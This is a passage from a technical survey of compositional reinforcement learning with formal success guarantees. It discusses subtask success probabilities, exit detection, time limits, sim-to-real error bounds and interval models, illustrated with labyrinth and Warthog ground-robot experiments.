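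Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, give each edge of the high-level graph a set of safe states and a policy that has to reach the next region without leaving that set. Along with the policy, their program learns a function $V$ of the state that is used to bound the probability of failure. $V$ is never negative, is at most 1 wherever the policy may start, and is at least some number $\lambda > 1$ in every unsafe state. Until the system reaches the next region or an unsafe state, the expected value of $V$ falls by at least a fixed amount at each step. A process that starts at 1 or below, never goes negative and falls on average reaches $\lambda$ with probability at most $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 20$, the policy therefore reaches the next region safely with probability at least 0.95, and the paper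 proves a tighter bound. This proof covers every starting state at once, which sampled test runs cannot do. It requires a known equation for the system's dynamics and a policy that reads the full state, so it would not work for the robot in the flat, which sees only the neighbouring cells.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no model of the dynamics but gives only an estimate. For each starting state, the program learns the probability that every step of an option's run is safe. For a single run, this is the product of the safety probabilities of its steps, so a run of ten steps that are each safe with probability 0.99 is safe with probability 0.904. The learned value estimates the average of this product over all the runs that may occur, each of which lasts at least one step and has a fixed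 maximum length. The value does not depend on how the system chooses among its options, so, like $p_c$, it still applies when the meta-policy changes. The program uses these values to make unsafe options less likely to be chosen. On a simulated city map, an agent that learned the values during training committed 87% fewer safety violations than one that used the same options without them. A high value does not imply that the option makes progress, since a robot that stands still until the run reaches its maximum length can be perfectly safe.

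## The labyrinth experiments: detecting exits and setting time limits

The theorem takes the subsystems' success probabilities as given. To obtain them, Neary and colleagues trained subsystems in a simulated labyrinth, using an algorithm to choose which ones to train and how reliable each had to be. The 2023 experiments include versions in which the agent sees its exact position, sees only images of its immediate surroundings, or rolls a ball under simulated physics.

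The first version is a grid of rooms. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom left corner with probability at least 0.95. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the task in failure. A state consists of the agent's cell and the direction it faces, which gives 1,600 states. At each step the agent chooses to turn left, turn right or move forward, but with probability 0.1 one of the other two actions happens instead. Each of the twelve subsystems, numbered 0 to 11, crosses one room. The shortest route uses subsystems 0, 4, 5 and 9 and passes the lava. A detour through subsystems 1, 3, 8, 10 and 11 avoids it.

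A subsystem receives a reward of 1 only when it reaches an exit state, so its expected total reward within the time limit equals its success probability. It is trained with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm, which here discounts rewards by 1% per step and therefore slightly favors reaching an exit sooner over reaching one more reliably. This doesn't distort the success estimates, which come from separate test runs. After each round of training, Neary and colleagues ran the subsystem 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and counted how often it reached an exit in time. This gives an average over entry states, but the theorem requires the worst case.

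### Splitting the target into subtask requirements

The algorithm begins by solving the bilinear program from the previous section, which gives each subsystem a requirement $p_c$. It then picks a subsystem whose estimated success $\hat\sigma_c$ falls short of its requirement (in the simplest version, the one with the largest gap), trains it for 50,000 steps, estimates its success again and returns to the program with two kinds of added constraint:

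- $p_c \ge \hat\sigma_c$ for every subsystem, since there is no reason to ask for less than a subsystem already achieves.
- $p_c \le \hat\sigma_c$ for a subsystem that has used up its budget of 500,000 training steps, since it is unlikely to improve further.

Neary and colleagues also change the objective from $\sum_c p_c$ to $\sum_c (p_c - \hat\sigma_c)$. This doesn't change the solution, because the estimates are constants when the program runs and can affect the solution only through the constraints. The loop ends when the best available meta-policy has a predicted success above 0.95, or when the program has no solution.

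In the flat, a target of 0.95 initially requires about 0.975 from each of the two subsystems. If $w$ exhausts its budget at 0.96, the program raises the requirement for $e$ to $0.95/0.96 \approx 0.990$. If $w$ cannot get past 0.94, even a perfect $e$ is not enough, and the engineer has to accept a lower target, allow more training or divide the task differently.

The labyrinth offers a second route. The algorithm first required success probabilities of 0.97 from subsystems 0 and 4 and 1.0 from subsystems 5 and 9. (The 0.97 is $\sqrt{0.95}$ rounded, so the unrounded values multiply to the 0.95 target.) Subsystem 4, which crosses the upper lava room, used up its training budget with an estimated success probability of only 0.88, after about 800,000 training steps across all subsystems. A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor, so no route that needs subsystem 4 could reach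 0.95. The program then switched to the detour, whose five subsystems each had to succeed with probability $0.95^{1/5} \approx 0.99$. This requirement is stricter than the one subsystem 4 failed, but the rooms are easier, and all five subsystems met it.

The whole process took about 1.5 million training steps, or 25 minutes on a laptop, while a single policy trained on the entire labyrinth needed roughly 30 million steps. Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because their system knew the entry and exit conditions of each subtask in advance. They also repeated the experiment with ten random seeds in the 2022 version. Subsystem 4 reached a success rate of roughly 0.8 in some runs and learned nothing useful in others, but all ten systems met the target by 1.4 million steps.

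In the image version, the agent receives a color picture of 140 by 140 pixels that shows only the area around it. Subsystem 4's estimated success rose from 0.88 to 0.94, but this is weak evidence that images help, given how much the subsystem varied between the ten repeated runs. The high-level model predicted 0.91 for the lava route, still four points short of the requirement, and the algorithm again switched to the detour.

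### Predicted and measured success

During training, Neary and colleagues also ran the complete system and compared its measured success rate with the high-level model's prediction. The two curves stay close, which they take as a sign that the predictions are accurate enough for planning and verification. The close match also suggests that success in this labyrinth depends little on where in its entry set a subsystem starts. The comparison does not test the theorem's inequality, because these predictions come from averages and could lie above or below the measured rate.

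The continuous version gave similar results. The agent pushes a ball with a force of up to one newton, and an exit state has the ball within 0.5 metres of a given point and moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The algorithm again tried the lava route first and then switched to the detour. It met the target after 450,000 steps, while a single policy had not met it after more than 13 million. Each entry set now contains infinitely many states, and Neary and colleagues acknowledge that sampling gives only a rough estimate of the worst case.

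Another experiment used four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. In the first, the algorithm trained three subsystems in 150,000 steps. By the fourth, it could assemble a plan entirely from subsystems it had trained earlier, and it predicted that the plan would meet the 0.95 target before the agent had taken a step there. The theorem permits this reuse because a valid $p_c$ holds from every entry state, whatever ran before. However, the room must behave the same way in its new place, and the policy must not rely on anything outside the room. Each policy in this experiment therefore observed the agent's position relative to the policy's own entry point instead of the start of the labyrinth.

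### Detecting an exit

All of these results depend on each subsystem stopping when it reaches an exit state. An agent that sees its exact state can check whether it has reached one. In the image version, Neary and colleagues assume that either the agent's own observations or an external signal ends each run at the right moment. A simulator can easily provide such a signal because it tracks the true state, but a robot in a real building would need another way to detect exits.

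Exits can be hard to detect in the flat. If the robot sees only the four cells that share an edge with its own, the northern doorway cell looks the same as most cells along the north wall of the west room, with a wall to the north and open floor on the other three sides. No program that uses only the current observation can tell these cells apart. A program that also uses earlier observations might do better, and a light barrier in the doorway would remove the ambiguity.

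Theoretical work often assumes that terminal states can be recognized from observations. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes a model by Patek in which a special observation accompanies every transition into the terminal state and never occurs otherwise. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) likewise considers only POMDPs in which the current observation shows whether the state is terminal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) points out that without such an assumption, a policy can reach its goal without any observation showing that it has.

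### Missed exits and false exits

In a missed exit, the robot reaches an exit state but the subsystem keeps running. If the subsystem then runs out of time, the path violates condition 4 and the run counts as a failure. The robot may also leave the exit set, come back and stop on the second visit. This path violates the corrected condition 3, which puts the switch at the first visit, but the violation is harmless because the next subsystem still starts in one of its entry states.

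An engineer can cover both cases by redefining success as stopping inside the exit set within the time limit. In the proof that counts runs, $q_c(s,s')$ then becomes the probability that $c$ stops in exit state $s'$ within the limit, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Missed exits lower $p_c$, but the bound still holds as long as the tests use the same detector as the finished system.

Suppose the engineer instead tests with a simulator's perfect detector and finds a success probability of 0.98 per subsystem. The real detector misses 3% of exits, and each miss leads to failure, so the true probability is $0.98 \times 0.97 \approx 0.95$. Over five subsystems, the system succeeds with probability 0.78, while the model predicts 0.90. Letting the robot wait in the doorway for a second look may not help much, because the detector would receive the same image.

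A false exit is worse, because the subsystem stops outside its exit set and the next one takes over in a state that may not be among its entry states. The path violates condition 3, since the state at the switching time is not in the class that the high-level path requires. The meta-policy also uses the wrong high-level state, because it infers the class from the subsystem that just finished. For example, if $w$ stops beside the north wall of the west room, $e$ starts steering around a pillar in another room. The bound $p_e = 0.75$ covers only starts from the two doorway cells, so the chance of success from beside the wall is unknown and could be zero.

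Whether the guarantee for the whole task still holds depends on how the engineer counts false exits. Suppose $w$ stops in the doorway in 90% of runs and beside the north wall in another 4%. If the engineer checks where the robot really is, the false exits count as failures, so $p_w$ is 0.90 and 0.675 is still a sound lower bound. Relying on the detector instead raises $p_w$ to 0.94 and the prediction to $0.94 \times 0.75 = 0.705$. But the true probability is only 0.675 if every robot that finds the doorway comes through its southern cell and $e$ never succeeds from the north wall. More tests with the same detector would not correct the error, because they would still count the false exits as successes.

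Both errors occur in current robots. *RMBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot manipulation tasks that require memory, includes a system with a classifier that decides when a subtask has ended. Replacing the classifier's output with the true signal raised the average success rate on one group of tasks from 28.5% to 45.3%. In a button-pressing task, the classifier sometimes reported success after a failed press. At other times it missed a successful press, and the robot pressed again. A missed exit can therefore waste time, and a subsystem that keeps acting can also undo or spoil what it has achieved.

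*Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) examines 65 failures of a real robot system and finds that faulty execution of movements, rather than missed detection, was the largest cause. In one of them, though, the robot had already put down a piece of bread, but the program that tracks progress didn't notice in time to start the next subtask. In *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026), agents stopped before the simulation budget ran out in 79% of 231 failed episodes. Some had wrongly declared success, but the figure also includes agents that gave up or reached a limit on planning turns.

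### Exits that depend on the observation history

Another approach is to define exits by what the robot has observed. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (Amato, Konidaris and colleagues, 2014) does this for teams of warehouse robots. Its macro-actions are options whose starting and stopping rules both depend on the robot's history of actions and observations, and the stopping rule assigns each history a probability of stopping. A robot always has its own history, so it can always apply both rules, and by definition it cannot miss an exit or stop at a false one.

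The uncertainty remains, however. With a rule such as "stop once there is a wall to the north and open floor on the other sides", $w$ ends in the doorway on some runs and beside the north wall on others. A sound bound $p_e$ would have to hold from all of these places, and from beside the north wall it might be zero. Amato and colleagues don't need such a bound because they evaluate complete policies using a full model of the environment, including the probabilities of its hidden states. Neary and colleagues want to avoid this calculation, so they have to know something about the hidden state at every switch.

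A detector with memory is compatible with their framework if its memory, like the policy's, resets at each switch. *The Option Keyboard* (2021) emphasizes the same restriction for semi-Markov options, which cannot depend on anything that happened before they began.

Sometimes engineers can change the environment to make the exits easy to detect. In *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets* (Steckelmacher, Roijers and colleagues, 2017), a small wheeled robot carries objects from a green terminal and a blue terminal to a central point. Each destination displays a QR code that the robot can read only from a few inches away, and an option ends when a code becomes readable.

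This determines the robot's location but not its next move. From the central point, the robot cannot see whether the green terminal still has objects, so Steckelmacher and colleagues use two options for the trip back from the green terminal, one for when it is full and one for when it is empty. Both drive the robot the same way, but another trip to green may follow only the first. In the terms of Neary and colleagues, a single return option would violate composability, because its exit set would include states with a full green terminal and states with an empty one, while the next trip to green may start only from states where the terminal is full. Splitting the option fixes this without giving the robot any further memory of where it has been.

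### Choosing the time limits

Even with perfect detection, $p_c$ depends on the time limit. Suppose a task runs five subsystems in a row, each with a 0.2 chance of reaching its exit at every step. A subsystem with limit $T$ succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^T$, so the whole task succeeds with probability $(1-0.8^T)^5$.

| Limit per subsystem | Success of one subsystem | Success of all five | Longest possible total |
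|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.893 | 0.57 | 50 steps |
| 20 steps | 0.988 | 0.94 | 100 steps |
| 25 steps | 0.996 | 0.98 | 125 steps |

A subsystem takes five steps on average, but a target of 0.95 for the whole task requires a limit of at least 21 steps. The limit has to allow for rare slow runs, which can occur in any of the five subsystems.

The last column follows from condition 4. A consistent path with $m$ subsystem runs has length

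$$n = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} (\tau_{i+1} - \tau_i) \le \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} T_{c_i}.$$

The guarantee therefore includes a deadline. With limits of 25 steps, the system finishes within 125 steps with probability at least 0.98. If the meta-policy allows cycles, the number of runs isn't fixed, so there is no fixed deadline. Time limits alone don't ensure that the system completes its task in finite time, although Neary and colleagues include them for that purpose. If the meta-policy kept sending the robot back to the middle of the west room, the robot would never finish, even if every run stayed within its limit. When cycles are allowed, $V_k$ from the proof by counting runs is more useful, because it bounds the probability of success within $k$ runs, which take at most $k$ times the longest limit.

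Counting timeouts as failures is conservative because it can only undercount successes. In the example, a subsystem that times out after its tenth step would still have a 0.2 chance of finishing on the eleventh, and without limits all five would eventually finish with probability 1. So 0.57 is a very loose lower bound on the probability that the robot eventually arrives.

Separate limits are wasteful for an owner with a strict deadline. If the five subsystems shared a limit of 50 steps, they would all finish in time with probability 0.98, compared with 0.57 when each has its own limit of 10, because fast runs would leave spare steps for slow ones. But each subsystem's success would then depend on how much time the earlier ones had used, so each state of the high-level model would have to include the number of steps left.

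### When a policy cannot see the remaining time

A time limit also changes what the best action is. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that a policy without access to the remaining time is effectively acting in a POMDP, even if it has access to everything else, because it cannot distinguish two situations that differ only in the remaining time.

In one example, a car in a slow queue must reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one slot with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit with three steps left, and that it stays where it is if it neither advances nor crashes. The best plan is to wait in the queue for two steps and overtake only on the last, which succeeds with probability $0.5 +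 0.5 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8) = 0.95$. A policy that depends only on the car's position has to use the same mixture of the two actions at every step. The best such policy chooses each action about half of the time and succeeds with probability 0.90.

Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the remaining time to the policy's input. If the limit is always the same, the policy can count the elapsed steps itself. Neary and colleagues define a policy as taking the whole history since the last switch as input, so it could count these steps. But the networks in the labyrinth experiments received only positions, velocities or images, with no clock.

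The same issue affects the safety values that Ascari and colleagues compute for options. They prove that if no option lasts more than $N$ steps, applying their equation repeatedly gives the exact values after at most $N$ rounds, whatever the initial guess. In this equation, the chance that an option stops depends only on the state, so if a step limit ends the option, the state has to include the step count.

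Running a subsystem without a clock lowers its success rate, but $p_c$ remains valid for the bound of Neary and colleagues. Each run starts with the full time limit, both in testing and in the complete system, so the measured success rate already includes the effect of the missing clock. This no longer holds if the complete system starts a subsystem with less than its full limit, for example because an earlier subsystem has used part of a shared time allowance.

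## The Warthog ground robot: estimated success rates and an inaccurate simulator

In the labyrinth, the system had to work in the same simulator that supplied its success rates. In their ground-robot study, Neary and colleagues instead trained policies in a simulator and then used them to drive a Warthog, a four-wheeled unmanned vehicle, around a building at a real test site. One policy that worked in simulation could never finish its subtask on the robot.

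### Three versions of the environment

The study uses three POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition and observation probabilities. The first is a fast simulator built with the video game engine Unity and photographs of the site. Its policies receive the robot's exact position and velocity. The second adds the complete control software that runs on the robot. Its policies receive position estimates computed from noisy simulated sensors, and messages between sensors, policies and motors are no longer synchronized. This software cannot run faster than real time, so the second simulator is too slow for training. The third POMDP is the physical robot.

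The robot must reach a goal with probability at least 0.95 and may pass the building on either side. Each of the ten subtasks is a drive from one location and heading to another. A subtask's entry set contains all states within 3.0 metres of its starting location and 0.5 radians (29 degrees) of its starting heading. Its exit set is smaller, with limits of 1.0 metre and 0.4 radians around the subtask's goal. Because one subtask's goal is the next one's start, each exit set lies inside the next entry set, as composability requires.

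The difference in size also protects against false exits. If the robot's position estimate is wrong by up to 2 metres when a subsystem stops, the next subsystem still starts within the permitted distance. The margin for heading is only 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees.

Neary and colleagues trained each policy for one million steps in the fast simulator. They then ran it 100 times from entry states drawn uniformly at random and used the fraction of successes as its estimated success rate. As in the labyrinth, this estimate is an average over entry states, but the theorem requires the success rate from the worst entry state.

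### Requirements that multiply to 0.90

The first route uses six subtasks in a row, $c_0$ to $c_5$. The estimates and the requirements from the bilinear program were:

| | $c_0$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | $c_4$ | $c_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Requirement | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Only $c_4$ fell short. After further training its estimate rose to 1.00, and Neary and colleagues concluded that the route met the 0.95 target.

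This conclusion does not follow from the printed requirements. If retraining had brought $c_4$ to exactly 0.95, every subtask would have met its printed requirement, but the predicted success of the route would have been $0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.97 \approx 0.903$, almost five points too low. With $c_1$ and $c_5$ at 0.98 and 0.97, $c_4$ would have to succeed with probability $0.95/(0.98 \times 0.97) \approx 0.9994$ for the route to reach 0.95.

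The conclusion does hold with the success rate actually estimated for $c_4$, since $0.98 \times 0.97 = 0.9506$. But this exceeds the target by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and 100 runs per subtask are too few to estimate success rates that precisely.

The robot completed the route in four hardware runs, and its paths were almost impossible to tell apart from those of five runs in the second simulator. But a system with a success probability of only 0.47 would complete four runs in a row about one time in twenty.

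### A barricade and a turn on loose gravel

Neary and colleagues then placed a barricade in the robot's path and added it to the fast simulator. The estimated success of $c_2$ fell to 0 and did not recover within the training budget. As in the labyrinth, the program switched to another route, which went around the other side of the building. The new route reused $c_0$ and $c_5$, so only $c_6$ to $c_9$ needed training.

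The new system completed five consecutive trials in the second simulator, but on the robot, $c_8$ never reached the heading its exit conditions required. Neary and colleagues suspect errors in the simulated dynamics, particularly for turns on loose gravel.

Five successes would have been weak evidence even if the simulator had been accurate, since they show only that the success probability is at least about 0.55, with 95% confidence. They were also poor evidence about the gravel, because the second simulator adds software and sensor noise to the fast simulator's physics. If the wheels grip too well in the fast simulator, they have the same error in the second.

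Neary and colleagues repaired the system by making the subtask easier, without changing the simulator's physics. They changed the headings in the entry and exit conditions of $c_8$ so that the robot no longer had to turn so sharply on that part of the site. The entry set of $c_8$ is tied to the exit set of $c_7$, and the exit set of $c_8$ to the entry set of $c_9$, so they retrained these three policies and kept the others. They report that the repaired system "consistently completes its task on hardware", but don't give the number of runs.

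The failure is consistent with the theorem, whose assumption concerns success rates in the environment where the system runs. The success rate of $c_8$ in that environment was apparently 0, but the high-level model used a rate from a different environment.

### How errors in the success rates add up

The loss from such errors can be calculated. Suppose the model uses $p_c$ for each subsystem, but the highest value that would satisfy the theorem's assumption on the robot is $p_c - \epsilon_c$. For a fixed meta-policy $\mu$, let $v(\tilde s)$ be the predicted probability of reaching the goal from high-level state $\tilde s$, and let $v'(\tilde s)$ be the prediction with the lower rates. Their difference $d = v - v'$ satisfies

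$$d(\tilde s) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}(\tilde s)} \mu(\tilde s, c)\Big[\epsilon_c\, v'(succ(c)) + p_c\, d(succ(c))\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the loss from the current run of $c$, and the second passes on the losses from later runs. Substituting the equation into itself again and again adds up the losses from all runs. Let $x_c$ be the expected number of runs of $c$ in the model with the original rates, which is the bilinear program's $x(\tilde s, c)$ summed over high-level states. If these numbers are finite,

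$$v(\tilde s_I) - v'(\tilde s_I) = \sum_c x_c\,\epsilon_c\, v'(succ(c)) \;\le\; \sum_c x_c\,\epsilon_c.$$

So the guarantee falls by at most the sum of the errors, each multiplied by the expected number of runs. On the Warthog's first route, the expected numbers of runs sum to 5.92, slightly less than six because the system sometimes fails early. If every true rate is 0.02 lower than its estimate, the guarantee falls by at most $5.92 \times 0.02 \approx 0.118$. The exact product falls from 0.951 to 0.841, a loss of 0.109.

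Cycles increase the effect of small errors. In the flat example, the subsystem $r$ drives the robot back to the middle of the west room. If the meta-policy picks $r$ 95% of the time, $r$ runs 13.8 times on average. By the simple bound, lowering its success rate from 0.98 to 0.97 can then reduce the robot's overall chance of success by up to 0.138. The actual reduction is 0.059, because that chance was already below one half, so a failed run of $r$ loses less than the bound assumes.

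Engineers can also measure the simulator's error at each time step, but the resulting bounds are usually much looser. If the simulated and real probabilities of any event differ by at most 0.001 at every step, the two success probabilities could differ by as much as 0.3 over a run of 300 steps. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a version for discounted costs, in which costs $t$ steps ahead have weight $\gamma^t$ and the bound on the effect of a per-step error grows roughly with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Comparing the success rates of whole subsystem runs avoids this looseness, because many errors in individual steps don't affect whether the robot arrives.

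### What the rollouts certify

Even with a perfect simulator, an estimated success rate of 1.00 does not mean that $p_c = 1$ is safe to use. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives a bound equivalent to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard bound for success rates. The bound excludes every success probability under which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability below $\alpha$. After $n$ successes in $n$ runs, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$.

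The simplest way to make several bounds hold together with 95% confidence is to divide the allowed 5% among them. The labyrinth's detour has five subsystems, and Neary and colleagues ran 300 tests for each estimate. Even if every test had succeeded, each subsystem would have a lower bound of $0.01^{1/300} \approx 0.985$, and the product of the five bounds would be about 0.93, so this method could not have certified the target of 0.95. For six subtasks, each with 100 successes in 100 runs, the product is only 0.75.

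The Warthog's estimated success rates of 0.98 for $c_1$ and 0.97 for $c_5$, each from 100 runs, mean two and three failures. If the new estimate for $c_4$ also came from 100 runs, the separate lower bounds are about 0.953 for each of the four subtasks without failures, 0.916 for $c_1$ and 0.901 for $c_5$. The product of these bounds is 0.68, compared with 0.951 for the product of the estimates. The calculation still assumes that the fast simulator is exact and that each subtask's success rate is the same from all entry states.

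Much of this loss comes from bounding each subsystem separately. For a fixed chain, we can bound the subsystems together. If they succeed with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, then $n$ tests of each all succeed with probability $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k)^n$. If the product were below $0.05^{1/n}$, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%. The lower bound for the whole chain is therefore $0.05^{1/n}$, however many subsystems it has. This gives 0.990 for 300 tests of each subsystem and 0.970 for 100.

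A 1957 construction by Buehler extends this idea to cases where some tests fail. The engineer ranks all possible test results from worst to best and finds the lowest system reliability that remains plausible given the observed result. This requires minimizing over all combinations of component success rates, and a search that stops before reaching the minimum gives an unsafely high limit. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) also computes a value that the true minimum cannot fall below, so the engineer can report a safe limit whenever the computation stops.

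The direct bound, however, applies only to a single chain chosen before the tests, while separate bounds hold for every meta-policy, including one that a model checker selects based on the results.

Repeated retraining and testing also makes it more likely that a policy passes by luck. A policy with a true success rate of 0.97 completes a test of 100 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. If engineers retrain it ten times without improving it and test it after each round, the chance of at least one perfect result is 39%. They can correct for this by dividing the allowed 5% chance of a false pass among all the tests, or by running a fresh test on the final policy only. Vincent and colleagues show that choosing the best of several policies requires a similar correction.

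### Why more rollouts cannot repair a wrong simulator

A million simulated runs of $c_8$ would have given no information about the gravel, and would have narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong success rate. Vincent and colleagues state explicitly that their simulator must exactly represent the randomness the robot will encounter.

Simulators can be inaccurate for other robots too. *CoRMA* (2026) compares methods for assembly tasks in which a robot must use contact forces to guide its movements. FORGE, an existing method, almost always succeeded at meshing gears and inserting pegs in simulation, but its success rates on the real robot were 25.0% and 12.5%, respectively.

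A certificate from simulation can still be useful for deciding what to try on hardware. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, train a controller on a gradually growing region of starting states. If enough random simulated scenarios produce no violation, they certify with a chosen confidence that violations are rare across that region. In physical tests on a quadrotor and a pole balanced on a cart, controllers certified for the larger, final regions worked better than those from the first stage. This supports using region size as a sign of controller quality, but the certified probability still refers to the simulated scenarios.

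### Correcting a guarantee for the gap

The simplest correction is to subtract an allowance for the gap from the certified probability. Vincent and colleagues give formulas for bounds that tolerate a given difference between simulation and reality. But the engineer has to choose the size of that difference, and nobody would have chosen nearly 1 for $c_8$ before trying it.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, measure the gap between a simple mathematical model of a small wheeled robot and a detailed simulator, instead of assuming its size. They fit a function that bounds the average difference between the model's and the simulator's next states for every state and action, then design a controller that tolerates differences of this size. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, while an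 earlier one that ignored the simulator's randomness collided in 44 of 1,000.

The formal guarantee of about 96% covers only the average path, not each individual run. The modelled robot can move at most 0.01 units per time step, but the gap function allows an error of about 0.11 units per step. No controller could stay on course with errors that large at every step, so one of the values is probably misprinted. More importantly for the Warthog, the gap function compares a model with a simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measurements on real robots to future work.

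Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do use real trials. They repeat each one in simulation with the same object and starting position, and use the average difference to correct a much larger set of simulated trials:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i).$$

Here $f$ is a simulated score, $y$ is a real one, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $N$ is the number of additional simulated trials. If the simulated trials average 0.95 and the robot scores 0.10 lower than the simulator on average in the paired trials, the corrected estimate is 0.85. The confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in the correction, so it is valid even if the simulator is very inaccurate.

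For a robot arm that picks up objects, a more efficient version of this estimator used 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulated ones to narrow the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. This took over 25% fewer real trials than reaching the same width with real trials alone.

Badithela and colleagues report saving 20 to 25% of the hardware trials in experiments where the simulator was useful. More simulation stops helping once the remaining uncertainty comes from the paired simulated and real trials. In one experiment, the simulated and real scores were almost uncorrelated, and adding simulated trials brought no gain.

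The accumulation formula can use a measured gap for each subtask. Suppose paired trials show, with joint 95% confidence, that the success rate of every subtask on the Warthog's first route is at most 0.03 lower on the robot than in the model. A prediction of 0.951 then becomes a lower bound of $0.951 - 5.92 \times 0.03 \approx 0.77$, provided that the trials cover the entry states that matter.

The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) does not need pairs. It tests each candidate value for the real success rate by betting against it, starting with a wealth of 1. For the candidate 0.9, a bet might multiply the wealth by 5.5 after a failure and by 0.5 after a success. If 0.9 is correct, the wealth stays the same on average, because $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the candidate can be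 excluded if the wealth reaches 20. Two failures at the start would be enough to exclude 0.9, since $5.5^2 \approx 30$.

The simulators only help choose the bets, and the real outcomes determine which bets win. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval remains valid. Chen and Weng tested the method on synthetic data and on results from a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a mobile manipulator. With at most 30 real trials, their intervals were about 32% narrower than those from the other methods they tested.

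Both approaches require running the new policy on the robot, which may be dangerous. Tangri and Calliess avoid this if a safe older policy is already in use. They reweight the older policy's recorded runs by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions. They deploy the new policy only if the resulting upper bound on its expected cost is below a limit. They also divide the allowed error probability over an unlimited series of updates, so that the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays below a fixed value. An inaccurate simulator can delay approval but doesn't invalidate the test. However, the older policy must take similar actions often enough, and the physical conditions must not change. The experiments so far use one simulator to stand in for the real world and a deliberately flawed one for training.

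For the Warthog, a few real runs of each subtask would have been enough to find the worst error. If a subtask fails in all of three attempts, its success rate is below 0.64 with 95% confidence. Ruling out small errors takes far more driving. Without simulation, certifying a success probability of 0.95 for the whole route would take 59 complete drives with no failures.

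## Interval models for subsystems whose success depends on where they start

A few real trials of each subtask would have exposed the Warthog's trouble on gravel, but a trial's result also depends on where it starts. The subsystem in the earlier example succeeds with probability 0.99 from one entry state and 0.80 from another, which averages 0.895 if tests start equally often from both. If three such subsystems run in a row and each starts in its worse state, a model that uses this average predicts a success probability of $0.895^3 \approx 0.717$, but the actual probability is $0.80^3 = 0.512$.

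Such lopsided entry distributions arise easily, because a policy trained to arrive quickly heads for the nearest exit state, and its reward does not depend on which exit states suit the next subsystem.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

An interval model gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability. This range covers the differences between the environment states that one high-level state stands for, as *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains. If each transition has a single probability instead, engineers have to compute the abstraction error separately and combine it with the result. According to *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), this makes the guarantee more conservative than building the error into each transition.

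In the flat, subsystem $e$ succeeds with probability 0.75 from the southern doorway cell and 0.95 from the northern one. Subsystem $w$ succeeds with probability 0.9, so the whole task succeeds with probability between 0.675 and 0.855. The lower figure is again the bound of Neary and colleagues, and it lets an owner who requires 0.60 accept the system. The upper figure lets an owner who requires 0.90 reject it. A requirement of 0.75 falls between the two, so the engineer has to tighten the range to determine whether the system meets it.

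Ranges can also change which subsystem a planner chooses. Suppose another subsystem could do the same job with probability 0.85 from every entry state. A planner that uses averages chooses the subsystem with rates of 0.99 and 0.80, while a worst-case planner chooses the one with 0.85. The worst-case planner's choice raises the success probability by 5 percentage points if the system always enters in the worse state and lowers it by 14 if the system always enters in the better one.

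### Robust abstract value iteration

Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021), in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, plan with such ranges for robots that move in continuous space. The user supplies a finite set $\tilde S$ of separate subgoal regions, such as the doorways of a building, which need not cover the whole space. Each option starts in one region and stops when it enters any other. From a particular state $s$, option $o$ reaches region $\tilde s'$ with the discounted probability

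$$\tilde T(s,o,\tilde s') = \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^t\, P(\tilde s', t \mid s, o),$$

where $P(\tilde s', t \mid s,o)$ is the probability of stopping there after exactly $t$ steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so late arrivals count for less. $\tilde T_{\inf}(\tilde s,o,\tilde s')$ and $\tilde T_{\sup}(\tilde s,o,\tilde s')$ are the lowest and highest values over all states $s$ in region $\tilde s$, and $\tilde R_{\inf}$ and $\tilde R_{\sup}$ do the same for the reward collected on the way. The algorithm then solves

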